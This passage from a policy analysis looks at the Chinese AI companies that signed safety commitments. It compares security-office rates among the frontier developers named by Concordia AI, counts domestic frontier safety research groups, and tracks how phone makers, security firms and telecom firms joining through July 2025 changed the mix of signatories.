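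An office's remit matters as much as its date. If a general security office counted without evidence that it covers AI models, the telecom operators and security vendors would all pass easily, and their results would mask any gaps among the companies with the most capable models. Calculating a separate rate for the eight developers that Concordia AI named partly avoids this problem. Three of the eight have a structure on record (38%), compared with one of the other nine signatories (11%). The difference may shrink or reverse as the open findings are settled.

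By the end of 2024, Concordia AI counted 24 Chinese research groups that worked regularly on frontier AI safety, each with a researcher who had led at least three papers. Only five were in private companies. Even if all five belonged to signatories, at least twelve of the seventeen signatories had no such group when they signed. A company can comply with Commitment I without publishing research, but the lack of such groups makes it less likely that the typical signatory had specialists in severe risks.

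General-model developers have since become a smaller share of signatories. The five companies that joined by July 2025 were two phone makers (Honor and Vivo), two security firms (Sangfor and Qi An-Xin) and a telecoms equipment maker (ZTE). Together with the eight companies covered here, they made up 13 of 22 signatories (59%), up from 8 of 17 (47%). If similar companies keep joining, the number of signatories with a security office will keep rising, whatever happens at DeepSeek, MiniMax or 01.AI.
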